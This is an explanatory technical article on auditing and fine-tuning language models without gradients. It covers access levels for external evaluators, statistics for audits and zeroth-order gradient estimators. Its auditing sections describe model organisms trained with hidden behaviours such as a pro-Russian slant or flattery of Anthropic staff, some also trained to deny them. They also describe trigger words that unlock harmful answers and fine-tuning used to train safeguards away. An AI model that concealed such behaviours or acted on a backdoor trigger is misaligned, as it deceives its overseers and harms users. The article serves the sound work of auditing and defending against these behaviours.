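# Auditing and fine-tuning language models without gradients

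## What an auditor or trainer can do at each level of access

Gradient-free methods test or change a language model by running it and watching its outputs, without the calculus used in ordinary training. An auditor may run the model on many different prompts, or make small changes to its internal numbers and run it again. A trainer can try a change to the model, check whether its score goes up, and move the model in that direction if it does. These methods suit people who lack the hardware or permission to use gradient-based ones. It is still unclear whether gradient-free methods find dangerous behaviour as reliably as methods that use full access.

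### Weights, loss and gradients

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Writing an answer takes one forward pass per token, because a program draws each token from the probabilities and adds it to the input before running the model again.

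Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backward through the model's layers to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The trainer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Nearly all training uses backpropagation because a single backward pass computes the rates for all the billions of weights.

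Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to give it a skill or manner it lacked. Updating every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A. If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and the rank is 64, B and A together have about one million numbers, compared with 67 million in W.

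Backpropagation takes a lot of memory because the computer must store the gradient and keep every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them. Adam, a very common update rule, also stores two running averages per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, the gradient another 16, and Adam's averages, at four bytes each, another 64. LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for the gradient and the averages, but it still has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass.

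Saving memory is one reason to do without gradients. Another is that some scores have no derivative with respect to the weights, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Reinforcement learning gets around this by differentiating the probability of the answer instead of its score, so it still needs backpropagation, unlike methods that use only the score. Outsiders usually have to work without gradients on closed commercial models because the developer keeps the weights private.

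### Six levels of access

Writers on AI audits usually distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they draw the lines in different places, so it is safer to ask what the user can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) puts fine-tuning under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and fine-tuning with a custom loss as white-box. Both papers count token probabilities as grey-box, whereas *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) calls its method black-box although it reads them. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" refers to the logs, prompts and tool-call records of a company that deploys somebody else's model.

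| Access | What the user can measure | What the user can change | Who runs backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sampled answers | The prompt | Nobody |
| Token probabilities | How likely each next token is | The prompt | Nobody |
| Provider's fine-tuning interface | Answers before and after training | The weights, indirectly, through training examples | The provider |
| Weights, forward passes only | Outputs and loss at any weight setting | Any weight | Nobody |
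| Activations | Intermediate results inside the model | Those results, during a run | Nobody |
| Full gradients | The exact slope of the loss for every weight or input | Any weight, by training on any differentiable loss | The user |

An auditor with only text access writes prompts, collects the answers and counts how often the suspect behaviour appears. A program can automate the search by altering a prompt, keeping the variants that bring out more of the behaviour, and altering those in turn. Developers can also make text access much more informative without exposing the weights. Charnock and colleagues list black-box options that include checkpoints from earlier in training, the model's raw written reasoning, and a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse.

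An auditor who can read token probabilities needs fewer samples to find rare outputs. Suppose a model starts its answer with a certain word once in ten thousand runs. An auditor would probably need thousands of runs to see that word in the text, but can read its probability of 0.0001 from a single forward pass. However, many interfaces show only the few most likely tokens, so they don't show a word this rare.

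A fine-tuning interface lets a user change a model's weights without seeing them. The user uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them using gradients on its own machines, and the user can then query the resulting model. For the user, access is still black-box. Auditors can use such an interface to test whether a little training brings out an ability that prompting did not, and attackers can use it to train safeguards away.

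Someone who holds the weights can do more than someone who can only send prompts, even without computing gradients. They can add random noise to the weights, run the model again and see how the answers change. They can also compare the loss at two weight settings, one on either side of the current one, to estimate the slope along that line. These methods are gradient-free but not black-box, because black-box describes the access the owner permits, while gradient-free describes what the user computes. A regulator who has only a chat window therefore cannot run an audit that adds noise to the weights, even if the audit takes little compute.

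Activations are the intermediate results of each layer in a forward pass. An auditor can read them for traces of something the text leaves out, or alter them during a run. One common method takes the difference between the activations on honest and dishonest answers and adds it to the activations while the model writes. Anyone with the weights can also record activations, so this level is distinct mainly when the provider hosts the model and shares selected internals through an interface. Casper and colleagues describe a stronger form of hosted access, called de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model, including computing gradients, but cannot copy its parameters.

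Full gradients show exactly how small changes to the weights or the input would affect a loss. A trainer can use the weight gradients to train on any differentiable loss. Input gradients indicate which changes to a prompt would most raise the probability of a suspect answer, so an auditor can search for bad prompts without relying on trial and error. How much access an audit needs is disputed. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum.

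Outsiders have mostly had the levels of access near the top of the table. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators are often restricted to black-box access and get days with a model instead of weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and the research lab Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By comparison, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

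Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their terms somewhat in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six-person team has company laptops and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. On 16 November OpenAI announced narrower access for four outside groups. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR may sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and see records from that run, while the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse model internals. Sampling is still access to outputs, though here the outputs come from models that the public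 never sees. Safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

An auditor of a fine-tuned model looks for behaviours that the training added beyond its declared purpose. A model sold as a customer-service assistant might also flatter every user, favour one country on policy questions, or answer dangerous requests written in a secret code. The auditor can often compare the model with the original, but a difference between the two proves little by itself, because harmless fine-tuning changes a model's outputs too. Sun and colleagues therefore work in two steps. They first find the tasks on which the two models' token probabilities differ most,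 and the five most likely tokens at each position were enough for this. They then search those tasks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the original's.

To test whether an audit method works, researchers need to know in advance what it should find. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) may have the largest collection so far, with 56 models trained from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The collection covers 14 behaviours, including a slant towards Russian interests in policy discussions and a habit of giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained in each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that display it or invented documents that describe it. The resulting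 models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would make an audit trivially easy, so the researchers then used two further training methods to stop them from admitting it, producing a separate set of models with each.

All the planted behaviours were trained in with LoRA adapters, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a long training run in which a behaviour emerges diffusely. Auditing success on model organisms is therefore some evidence of how well the methods would find real hidden behaviours, but it probably overstates it.

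### Misses, false alarms and the zero-count bound

An audit can miss a behaviour that is present (a false negative) or flag a model that has nothing wrong with it (a false positive). Most audits produce a score, and the auditor flags models that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad models but also flags more good ones.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured both missed attacks and false alarms. They fine-tuned eight models with known attacks and five for harmless purposes, all through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. A language model acting as auditor then examined each one 20 times, with tools for reading the training data and querying the model before and after fine-tuning, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. With all the tools available and the threshold set for a 1% false positive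 rate, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks. With the threshold set for no false alarms, it caught 6.2%. A single audit accounts for this drop, because the harmless models received only 100 audits in total. With so few audits, one false alarm is also compatible with a true rate of around 5%.

Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, a provider would get many false alarms. If customers submitted 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 of them were attacks, the audit would catch 56 attacks, miss 44 and raise 999 false alarms. About one in nineteen flagged jobs would be an attack.

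The same experiment shows that access to the training data also matters. At the 1% setting, an auditor that could only read the training data caught 23.1% of the attacks, while one that could only query the models caught 1.4%.

AuditBench, by contrast, has no clean models. Its automated investigator submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right, so wrong guesses don't lower its score. The benchmark measures how often a method misses a hidden behaviour, and a method that does well on it could still flag every harmless model.

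Audits often find no instances of the behaviour they test for, and the number of trials then limits what the auditor can conclude. Let p be the rate at which the model shows the behaviour. The chance of seeing no hits in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For small p, this is close to 3/n. Thirty trials without a hit put the rate below 9.5%, and 300 put it below 1%. Putting it below one in a million takes about three million trials without a hit.

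The trials must be independent, and 300 answers to one prompt give information only about that prompt. The grader must also recognise a hit. Most seriously, the bound holds only for the distribution of prompts the auditor sampled. Egler and colleagues print an example of benchmark output in which a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4% of a set of dangerous requests, but to 57% when a trigger word preceded them. The AuditBench model that praises Anthropic staff behaves normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never poses as an Anthropic researcher could miss the behaviour no matter how many answers they collect.

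## Estimating gradients from forward passes

An auditor who has the weights can learn about the gradient by measuring the loss at a few nearby weight settings. Recovering the whole gradient of a large model this way would take billions of forward passes. Estimating only its length takes about a hundred, and measuring the slope of the loss along one chosen direction takes two.

A model's d weights form a list θ, and g is the gradient of the loss L(θ) with respect to θ. A direction v is also a list of d numbers, and moving along it changes the weights from θ to θ + tv, where t sets the size of the step. The directional derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with t at t = 0. It equals g·v, the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of v.

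### The two-point estimator

Draw a random direction z by taking each of its d entries independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Choose a small step size μ, and run the model on the same examples at θ + μz and at θ − μz. The two-point estimator of the gradient is

ĝ = [(L(θ + μz) − L(θ − μz)) / (2μ)] z

The part in square brackets is a single number, the approximate slope of the loss along z. Multiplying it by z gives a list of d numbers that a trainer can use in place of the gradient. Malladi, Gao and colleagues built their fine-tuning method MeZO on this estimator (*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, 2023).

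A Taylor expansion shows why it works. With H for the second derivatives of the loss and T for the third,

L(θ ± μz) = L(θ) ± μ(g·z) + (μ²/2) z·Hz ± (μ³/6) T(z, z, z) + …

Subtracting the Taylor expansion of L(θ − μz) from that of L(θ + μz) cancels L(θ) and the curvature term. Dividing by 2μ leaves g·z plus an error of (μ²/6) T(z, z, z) and smaller terms, where g is the gradient and T is the third derivative of L at θ.

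The average of (g·z)z over many draws of z approaches g. Its first entry is the average of z₁(g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …). Mixed products such as z₁z₂ average to zero because the entries of z are independent with mean zero, while z₁² averages to 1, so only g₁ is left. The same holds for every other entry. The mean of the estimator is therefore g plus an error proportional to μ², so halving the step size cuts this error to about a quarter.

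For any μ, the mean of the gradient estimate is exactly the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of L(θ + μz) over all z. Malladi and colleagues suggest that this smoothing may help training because it favours regions where the loss is flat.

Other estimators can use fewer forward passes. A one-sided estimator uses (L(θ + μz) − L(θ))/μ and can reuse L(θ) for every direction, so 50 directions take 51 forward passes instead of 100, but the curvature term no longer cancels. A one-point estimator uses L(θ + μz)/μ alone. It also has the right mean, but if the loss is 2 and μ is 0.001, it multiplies z by about 2,000 whatever the slope is, and averaging that out would take an enormous number of draws. Malladi and colleagues briefly tested a more promising one-point design and still found it less efficient than the two-point estimator for the same number of forward passes.

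### Exact slopes from forward-mode differentiation

A program can also use forward-mode differentiation to compute g·v exactly in one forward run. It replaces each number a in the calculation with a pair a + bε, where b is the rate at which a changes along v, and follows the rule ε² = 0. For example, if a weight w is 3 and changes at rate 1, squaring its pair gives (3 + ε)² = 9 + 6ε, and 6 is the derivative of w² at w = 3. The program applies the rule to every addition and multiplication in the model, which gives the final loss paired with its directional derivative, g·v. Programmers call this derivative a Jacobian-vector product. The method uses no step size, so it avoids both curvature error and the subtraction of two nearly equal losses.

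*Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation for Optimization Algorithms* (Shukla and Shin, 2023) gives bounds of 2 to 2.5 times the arithmetic of an ordinary evaluation for forward mode in one direction. Backpropagation takes 3 to 4 times as much as an ordinary evaluation and returns all d rates of change. The advantage of forward mode is that it needs at most about twice the memory of an ordinary evaluation, however long the calculation is, whereas the memory for backpropagation grows with the number of operations. Storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest slows that growth but doesn't stop it.

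Storing the random vector v reduces the memory saving for language models, because v is as large as the model. Malladi and colleagues put the total at slightly more than twice the memory needed for inference. MeZO avoids storing v by regenerating it from a random seed each time it is needed.

Forward mode needs no backward pass, so anyone who can run the model's code on their own machine can use it. But it isn't a zeroth-order method, because those use only values of the loss. It also needs a score that has a derivative. If the score is the fraction of questions answered correctly, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, so forward mode returns zero. A two-point comparison with a larger step may detect a difference.

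### Seven billion dimensions

Even if the slope g·z is exact, the estimate (g·z)z lies along the random direction z, which is almost perpendicular to the gradient g in a space with billions of dimensions.

A Gaussian z is equally likely to point any way, so we can rotate the axes until g lies along the first one. Then g·z is ‖g‖z₁, where ‖g‖ is the length of g, and the squared length of the estimate is

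‖g‖² z₁² (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)

The term z₁⁴ averages 3 and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, so the mean squared length is (d + 2)‖g‖². This agrees with Shukla and Shin's result for Gaussian directions.

Averaging the estimates from q independent directions helps. The squared length of their sum contains q terms with mean (d + 2)‖g‖², and q(q − 1) cross terms with mean ‖g‖². Dividing by q² gives

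E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² (d + q + 1)/q

If every direction instead has a fixed length of √d, the numerator becomes d + q − 1, as Malladi and colleagues derive. The difference is negligible for a large model.

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The inner product of ĝ and g averages ‖g‖². Dividing this average by ‖g‖ and by the typical length of ĝ gives a typical cosine of about √(q/(d + q + 1)). For a model with 7 billion weights, the typical cosines are as follows:

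| Random directions | Forward passes | Typical cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.000012 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0004 |
| 1 million | 2 million | 0.012 |
| 2.3 billion | 4.7 billion | 0.5 |
| 7 billion | 14 billion | 0.71 |

Simple averaging wastes a little information. The best combination of q random directions typically has a cosine of √(q/d) with the gradient, so it would reach 0.5 with 1.75 billion directions instead of 2.3 billion. Finding that combination requires solving a system of q equations, which is infeasible at this size. With either method, the main obstacle is that q slopes provide only q numbers, while the gradient has 7 billion.

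Trainers can tolerate a tiny cosine better than auditors can. The inner product of (g·z)z with g is (g·z)², which is never negative, so with exact slopes every estimate gives a downhill step, as Shukla and Shin point out. Over many steps the useful parts add up, while the random parts partly cancel. However, the trainer has to take smaller steps. In the general case, Malladi and colleagues find that the largest safe learning rate shrinks by a factor of q/(d + q − 1), though they argue that fine-tuning a pretrained model is much easier than the general case. An auditor who wants to know which weights drive a behaviour learns almost nothing from a thousand random directions. Perturbing only a small subset of the weights makes d smaller, but someone has to choose the subset.

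### The length of the gradient

The slopes are much more useful for estimating the gradient's length. The slope g·z is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance ‖g‖². The average of q squared slopes is therefore an unbiased estimate of ‖g‖². Its relative standard error is √(2/q), which doesn't depend on the number of weights d. With fifty directions, the relative standard error is 20% whether the model has 7 thousand weights or 7 billion.

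The exact distribution also gives a 95% confidence interval. Measuring 50 slopes takes 100 forward passes. The sum of their squares, divided by ‖g‖², follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, so it lies between 32.36 and 71.42 with 95% probability. The interval for ‖g‖² therefore runs from 50/71.42 to 50/32.36 times the estimate, or 0.70 to 1.55 times. For the length ‖g‖, it runs from 0.84 to 1.24 times the estimate.

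The length of the gradient measures how sensitive a loss is to the weights. If the loss is the negative log probability of an answer that the auditor finds suspicious, a long gradient means that a small change to the weights, in the right direction, would make the answer much more or less likely. An auditor could compare this sensitivity across prompts, or between a fine-tuned model and its base. Gradient Cuff, which detects jailbreak prompts, estimates a gradient length similarly, but perturbs the representation of the prompt instead of the weights.

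A small gradient does not show that a model is safe. If the model already gives the suspicious answer with near certainty, the loss is close to zero and its gradient usually is too, so the auditor would need to check the loss as well.

### Slopes along a known direction

Random directions do badly because they are unrelated to the behaviour, but an auditor often has a direction that is related to it. An auditor with both sets of weights can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the exact direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. Dividing this difference by its length gives a unit vector u, and estimating the slope g·u takes two forward passes for any d.

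Suppose the auditor measures this slope at the fine-tuned weights, using the loss on a suspicious answer. A negative slope means moving further in the same direction would make the answer more likely. Dividing the slope by an estimate of ‖g‖ gives the cosine between u and the gradient, so the auditor can get both the slope and the cosine with 102 forward passes. Even a cosine of 0.01 would be about 800 times larger than the typical value for a random direction in a 7-billion-weight model, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

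The test requires the auditor to already have a prompt and an answer to check, and the slope describes only how the loss changes very close to the current weights. A behaviour that fine-tuning has fully established may therefore have a slope near zero. For this reason, comparing the loss at the base weights with the loss at the fine-tuned weights is also useful. This comparison takes two passes as well, and it captures the whole change.

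Changing a model's activations in a known direction can affect its answers much more than changing them by the same amount in a random direction. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions and reworded versions of them. In 72 cases where the model answered only the original correctly, they took the difference between its hidden states for the two versions at layer 54 of 64 and added half of it to the hidden state for the reworded question. This raised the correct answer's margin, which is its raw score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, by 2.15 on average and corrected 51% of the mistakes. Random changes of the same length raised the margin by 0.013 and corrected 3%.

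This contrast should be even larger in weight space, which has far more dimensions than the few thousand in a hidden state. But the researchers computed the useful direction separately for each case, from a matched pair of inputs, so the experiment isn't evidence that one direction would repair every mistake.

### Curvature, rounding and noise

The interval from 0.70 to 1.55 assumes that the measured slopes are exact. If they aren't, intervals computed this way can contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. Adding directions then lowers that rate further, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

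Curvature makes the gradient estimate inaccurate when μ is too large. A step that is small for each weight can still be long overall, because the length of μz is about μ√d for a model with d weights. With 7 billion weights and μ = 0.001, the length is about 84.

One-sided slopes are especially vulnerable to error from curvature. This error is (μ/2) z·Hz, and z·Hz averages the trace of H, which is the sum of the curvatures along all the axes. If the curvature is spread over many dimensions, z·Hz hardly varies between draws, so every slope is off by nearly the same amount. With a trace of 2,000 and μ = 0.001, the error averages 1. If ‖g‖² is really 1, the squared slopes then average about 2 and the interval runs from 1.4 to 3.1, which excludes the true value. Two-sided slopes cancel this error, leaving only the smaller error from third and higher derivatives.

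Hu and colleagues tested how far off a gradient can be when predicting the effect of a large change to a hidden state. For 601 pairs of questions, they replaced one hidden state in the original question's run with the corresponding one from the reworded question, then compared the change in margin with the gradient's prediction. On average, the margin changed by 0.90, ignoring sign, and the prediction was off by 0.18. Adding up slopes at many points along the path between the two states reduced the error to 0.13. In exact arithmetic, using enough points should eliminate the error, but doubling their number made almost no difference, so low-precision arithmetic is a likely cause of at least some of what remained.

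Rounding causes errors when μ is too small. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. Weights closer to zero have finer spacing and may still change, so the model moves along a distorted version of z. An auditor can make the changes in 32-bit precision, which takes more memory, or at least record the change that remains after rounding and calculate the slope along it.

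The losses also have rounding errors, and the estimator divides the difference between the losses by 2μ. Shukla and Shin describe the resulting error as proportional to the machine precision divided by the step size. In some of their double-precision experiments, a step of 10⁻¹² did no visible harm, but the loss in those problems fell to zero at the solution, so the rounding errors were tiny too. They did see the effect in single precision. A language model usually has a loss well above zero and often runs in 16 bits, so auditors can't count on such small steps.

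Hu and colleagues ran into this problem when testing gradient directions. For each of their 601 pairs, they planned to move the hidden state along the gradient of the margin and along directions perpendicular to it. Each move was to be a tenth as long as the difference between the two versions' hidden states. After rounding to bfloat16, 536 of the 601 groups of edits fell outside the researchers' tolerances for length and direction. In the 65 groups that passed, moving along the gradient changed the margin by 2.38 (95% interval 2.25 to 2.54), and moving perpendicularly changed it by 0.012 (−0.007 to 0.032).

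Calculus predicts this contrast, so the result is mainly a check that the gradient and the edits worked properly. It covers only 11% of the planned cases, and the cases that survive rounding may differ from the rest. Still, excluding the failed cases was better than enlarging the edits until they passed or counting the failures as zero effects. An auditor who didn't check the perturbations after rounding could easily conclude that a model doesn't respond to a change that was never made.

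**Noise** enters when the two losses come from different examples or different sampled answers. Suppose each loss has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The error in the slope then has a variance of s²/(2μ²), and the average squared slope becomes

‖g‖² + s²/(2μ²)

With s = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, the extra term is 50. If ‖g‖² is 1, the auditor gets an estimate of about 51 and an interval from about 36 to 79. The estimate is too high on average because squaring makes errors of either sign positive.

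Using the same examples for both runs, as the two-point estimator above does, removes most of this noise. The slopes then describe the gradient on that batch. On average, its squared length still exceeds that of the full-data gradient, by an amount inversely proportional to the batch size. An auditor can remove this excess by measuring the slope along each z on two independent batches and averaging the products of the two slopes instead of the squared slopes. The batch errors are independent, so they cancel on average. This takes four forward passes per direction, and the simple chi-squared interval no longer applies.

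Measurements from sampled text are noisier than a loss on fixed text. If a model shows a behaviour in 10% of its answers and the auditor samples 200 answers at each weight setting, each measured rate has a standard error of 0.021. With μ = 0.001, the estimated slope then has a standard error of about 15. Reusing the random seed helps only until the two models choose different tokens, because all the text after that can differ. If the auditor knows which answer to look for, it's much better to keep the text fixed and compare the probabilities the model gives it at each weight setting.

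The best step size μ balances the error from curvature against the error from rounding and noise. If curvature adds an error of aμ² to a two-sided slope, and rounding and noise add r/μ, the total is smallest at μ = (r/(2a))^(1/3). Auditors rarely know a or r, but they can repeat the measurement with half and double the step size, and distrust the slope if it changes much.

### Better directions and unbiased estimates

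Two papers from 2025 study whether a better design could reduce the estimator's own errors. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Ma and Huang (2025) considered only distributions of directions that give the right gradient on average, up to a constant factor, and found two kinds that minimize the estimator's variance as μ goes to zero.

In the first kind, all directions have the same length. Examples include points on a sphere, lists of random +1s and −1s, and steps along one randomly chosen weight at a time. Gaussian directions vary in length, so they do not reach the minimum. A single gradient estimate has a mean squared length of (d + 2)‖g‖² with Gaussian directions and d‖g‖² with fixed-length directions. With d = 7 billion, using fixed-length directions reduces this value by less than one part in a billion.

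Shukla and Shin reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They shrink the estimate towards zero, which reduces the mean squared error. Even with the best shrinkage and the best independent random entries, the error from one direction is (1 − 1/d)‖g‖², compared with ‖g‖² for guessing that the gradient is zero. For a large model, a single random direction is therefore hardly better than this guess for reconstructing the gradient.

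Ma and Huang's second kind of direction always has a slope of the same size, with (g·v)² equal to a fixed multiple of ‖g‖². The total variance is the same as for fixed-length directions, but the estimate is more accurate for the weights where the gradient is large, which could help if a few weights matter much more than the others. Choosing such directions requires the gradient, which is what the user is trying to find, so in practice the researchers substitute an estimate of it. They report faster training and higher final accuracy on a sentiment task with OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and say the gains hold under specific conditions.

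*On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) removes the bias that comes from a finite step size. For step sizes μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on that shrink toward zero, the exact slope equals the one-sided slope at μ₁, plus the change in slope from μ₁ to μ₂, plus the change from μ₂ to μ₃, and so on. Instead of computing infinitely many changes, a program can pick one at random and divide it by the probability of picking it. On average, the result equals the sum of all the changes.

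The function eˣ has a slope of 1 at x = 0, but a one-sided step of 1 gives an estimate of 1.718. Suppose each later step is half the one before, and the program picks the first correction with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. It then returns 0.877 half the time, 1.073 a quarter of the time and 1.151 an eighth of the time, with further values approaching 1.218. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 1.

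Ma and Huang's full estimator needs four loss values per direction, and they also give versions that need three, two or one. The one-value version can have infinite variance. With well-chosen steps and probabilities, the variance of the others is of the same order as that of the ordinary two-point estimator. Ma and Huang report that their estimators train language models faster and to higher accuracy for the same number of loss evaluations.

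For a model with billions of weights, bias is a smaller problem than variance. Removing the bias still leaves a variance term of about d‖g‖², so the cosines in the table hardly change. The method also relies on occasionally taking very small steps, and its guarantees assume exact values of the loss. Ma and Huang acknowledge that when the values are noisy, smaller steps amplify the noise. Rounding in a 16-bit model should cause a similar problem, since the smallest steps may not change most of the weights.

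## Choosing which weights to perturb

For a model with d weights and gradient g, a two-point estimate of the gradient has a mean squared length of about d‖g‖². Perturbing fewer weights can reduce the noise, but this helps a trainer only if the chosen weights hold more than their share of the gradient. An auditor also risks missing the behaviour they are looking for, because it may depend on weights they never perturb.

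### Random masks

A mask is a list of d ones and zeros that marks which weights to perturb. Suppose a program draws a new mask m for every estimate, making each entry 1 with probability p, and draws z from a normal distribution as before. It then perturbs the weights along v, whose entries are vᵢ = mᵢzᵢ.

Multiplying the slope g·v by v gives an estimate of g that is too small on average. Its entry i averages gᵢ times the mean of vᵢ², which is p, so the estimate averages pg instead of g. Dividing it by p corrects this.

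The corrected estimate has a squared length of (g·v)²‖v‖²/p². When we average it, the mixed products in (g·v)² vanish and leave a term gⱼ²vⱼ²‖v‖² for each weight j. Within that term, vⱼ⁴ averages 3p, and each of the other d − 1 products vⱼ²vᵢ² averages p², because the mask has to include both weights. So

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² [3p + (d − 1)p²]/p² = ‖g‖² (d − 1 + 3/p)

With p = 1 this is the dense result, d + 2. With p = 0.01 it is d + 299, which for 7 billion weights is larger by about one part in 24 million. Each estimate has a hundredth as many nonzero entries, but their squares are on average a hundred times larger, so random sparsity doesn't reduce the variance. A trainer who forgets to divide by p will see shorter, less noisy updates, but the useful part of each update shrinks by the same factor, as if they had lowered the learning rate.

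Masking whole layers at random is slightly worse. If the mask includes or excludes each block of n weights as a whole, the same calculation gives a mean squared length of ‖g‖² [d − n + (n + 2)/p]. With 32 equal layers and p = 0.2, this is 12.5% greater than for dense perturbations.

### Subsets that hold more than their share

If the program perturbs the same s weights every time, and these weights hold a share ρ of the squared gradient, the estimate has a mean squared length of (s + 2)ρ‖g‖² and its inner product with g averages ρ‖g‖². Its typical cosine with the gradient is therefore √(ρ/(s + 2)). This agrees with the result derived in *Wanda-Guided Sparse Perturbations for Efficient Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2026).

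Perturbing all d weights gives a cosine of 1/√(d + 2). Perturbing only a fraction r of them, with a fraction ρ of the squared gradient, multiplies that cosine by about √(ρ/r). If 1% of the weights have 30% of the squared gradient, the cosine is √30, or about 5.5, times larger. A random 1% has 1% of the squared gradient on average, so choosing weights at random doesn't increase the cosine.

For a model with 7 billion weights, a 5.5-fold gain raises the cosine for one direction from 0.000012 to 0.000065. That is still tiny, but reaching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 2.4 million directions instead of 71 million. However, the cosine can never exceed √0.3, or about 0.55, because 70% of the squared gradient lies on weights that the program does not perturb.

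Real gradients seem uneven enough for this to help. When Wen and colleagues computed gradients for LLaMA-3.2-3B during an ordinary training run, the 5% of weights that their method selects held over 40% of the squared gradient, which would make the cosine about 2.8 times larger. A small subset can also be enough for a whole training run. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) trained only the weights with the highest Fisher information, which is roughly the average squared gradient. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of full training's improvement on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and training 5% gave 99%. Random subsets of the same size did substantially worse. But measuring Fisher information normally takes backpropagation, so someone limited to forward passes needs a substitute.

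### Selecting weights with forward passes

In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is the product of the activation that enters through it and an error signal at the layer's output. Weights with large input activations therefore tend to have large gradients, and a forward pass is enough to measure activations. Wen and colleagues run the model on 128 examples of the task and multiply the size of each weight by the overall size of its input activation. This product is the Wanda score, from research on pruning (deleting unneeded weights). They perturb the highest-scoring weights in each row of each matrix.

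The activation probably matters more than the weight's size, since the size doesn't appear in the formula for the weight's gradient. Choosing the largest weights captured less of the gradient than choosing weights at random.

Wen and colleagues trained two models of 3 billion weights for 20,000 steps on each of six tasks, including judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These are the average scores over five random seeds:

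| Method | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| MeZO, perturbing all weights | 74.4 | 85.4 |
| MeZO on a random subset | 76.4 | 86.0 |
| MeZO on the smallest weights | 77.7 | 86.6 |
| MeZO on the highest Wanda scores | 79.1 | 86.9 |
| The same, with scores refreshed during training | 79.8 | 87.0 |
| Backpropagation on all weights | 86.5 | 87.5 |

On the LLaMA model, a fixed Wanda mask beats plain MeZO by 4.7 points, but a random subset also beats it by 2.0. The cosine formula predicts no gain from a random subset, so those 2.0 points probably come from something else, such as differences in tuning. Even the best mask closes less than half of the gap to backpropagation. On MNLI, a harder version of the sentence task, the fixed mask scored 61.2 and backpropagation 82.6.

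The row for the smallest weights refers to an earlier method, Sparse-MeZO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). It sets a size threshold for each layer before training, then perturbs only the weights below that threshold at every step. It compares weights with the threshold during the forward pass, so it doesn't have to store a mask. On RTE, a small sentence-pair task, *Sparse MeZO* reports accuracy 9 points higher than MeZO's and training 3.5 times as fast.

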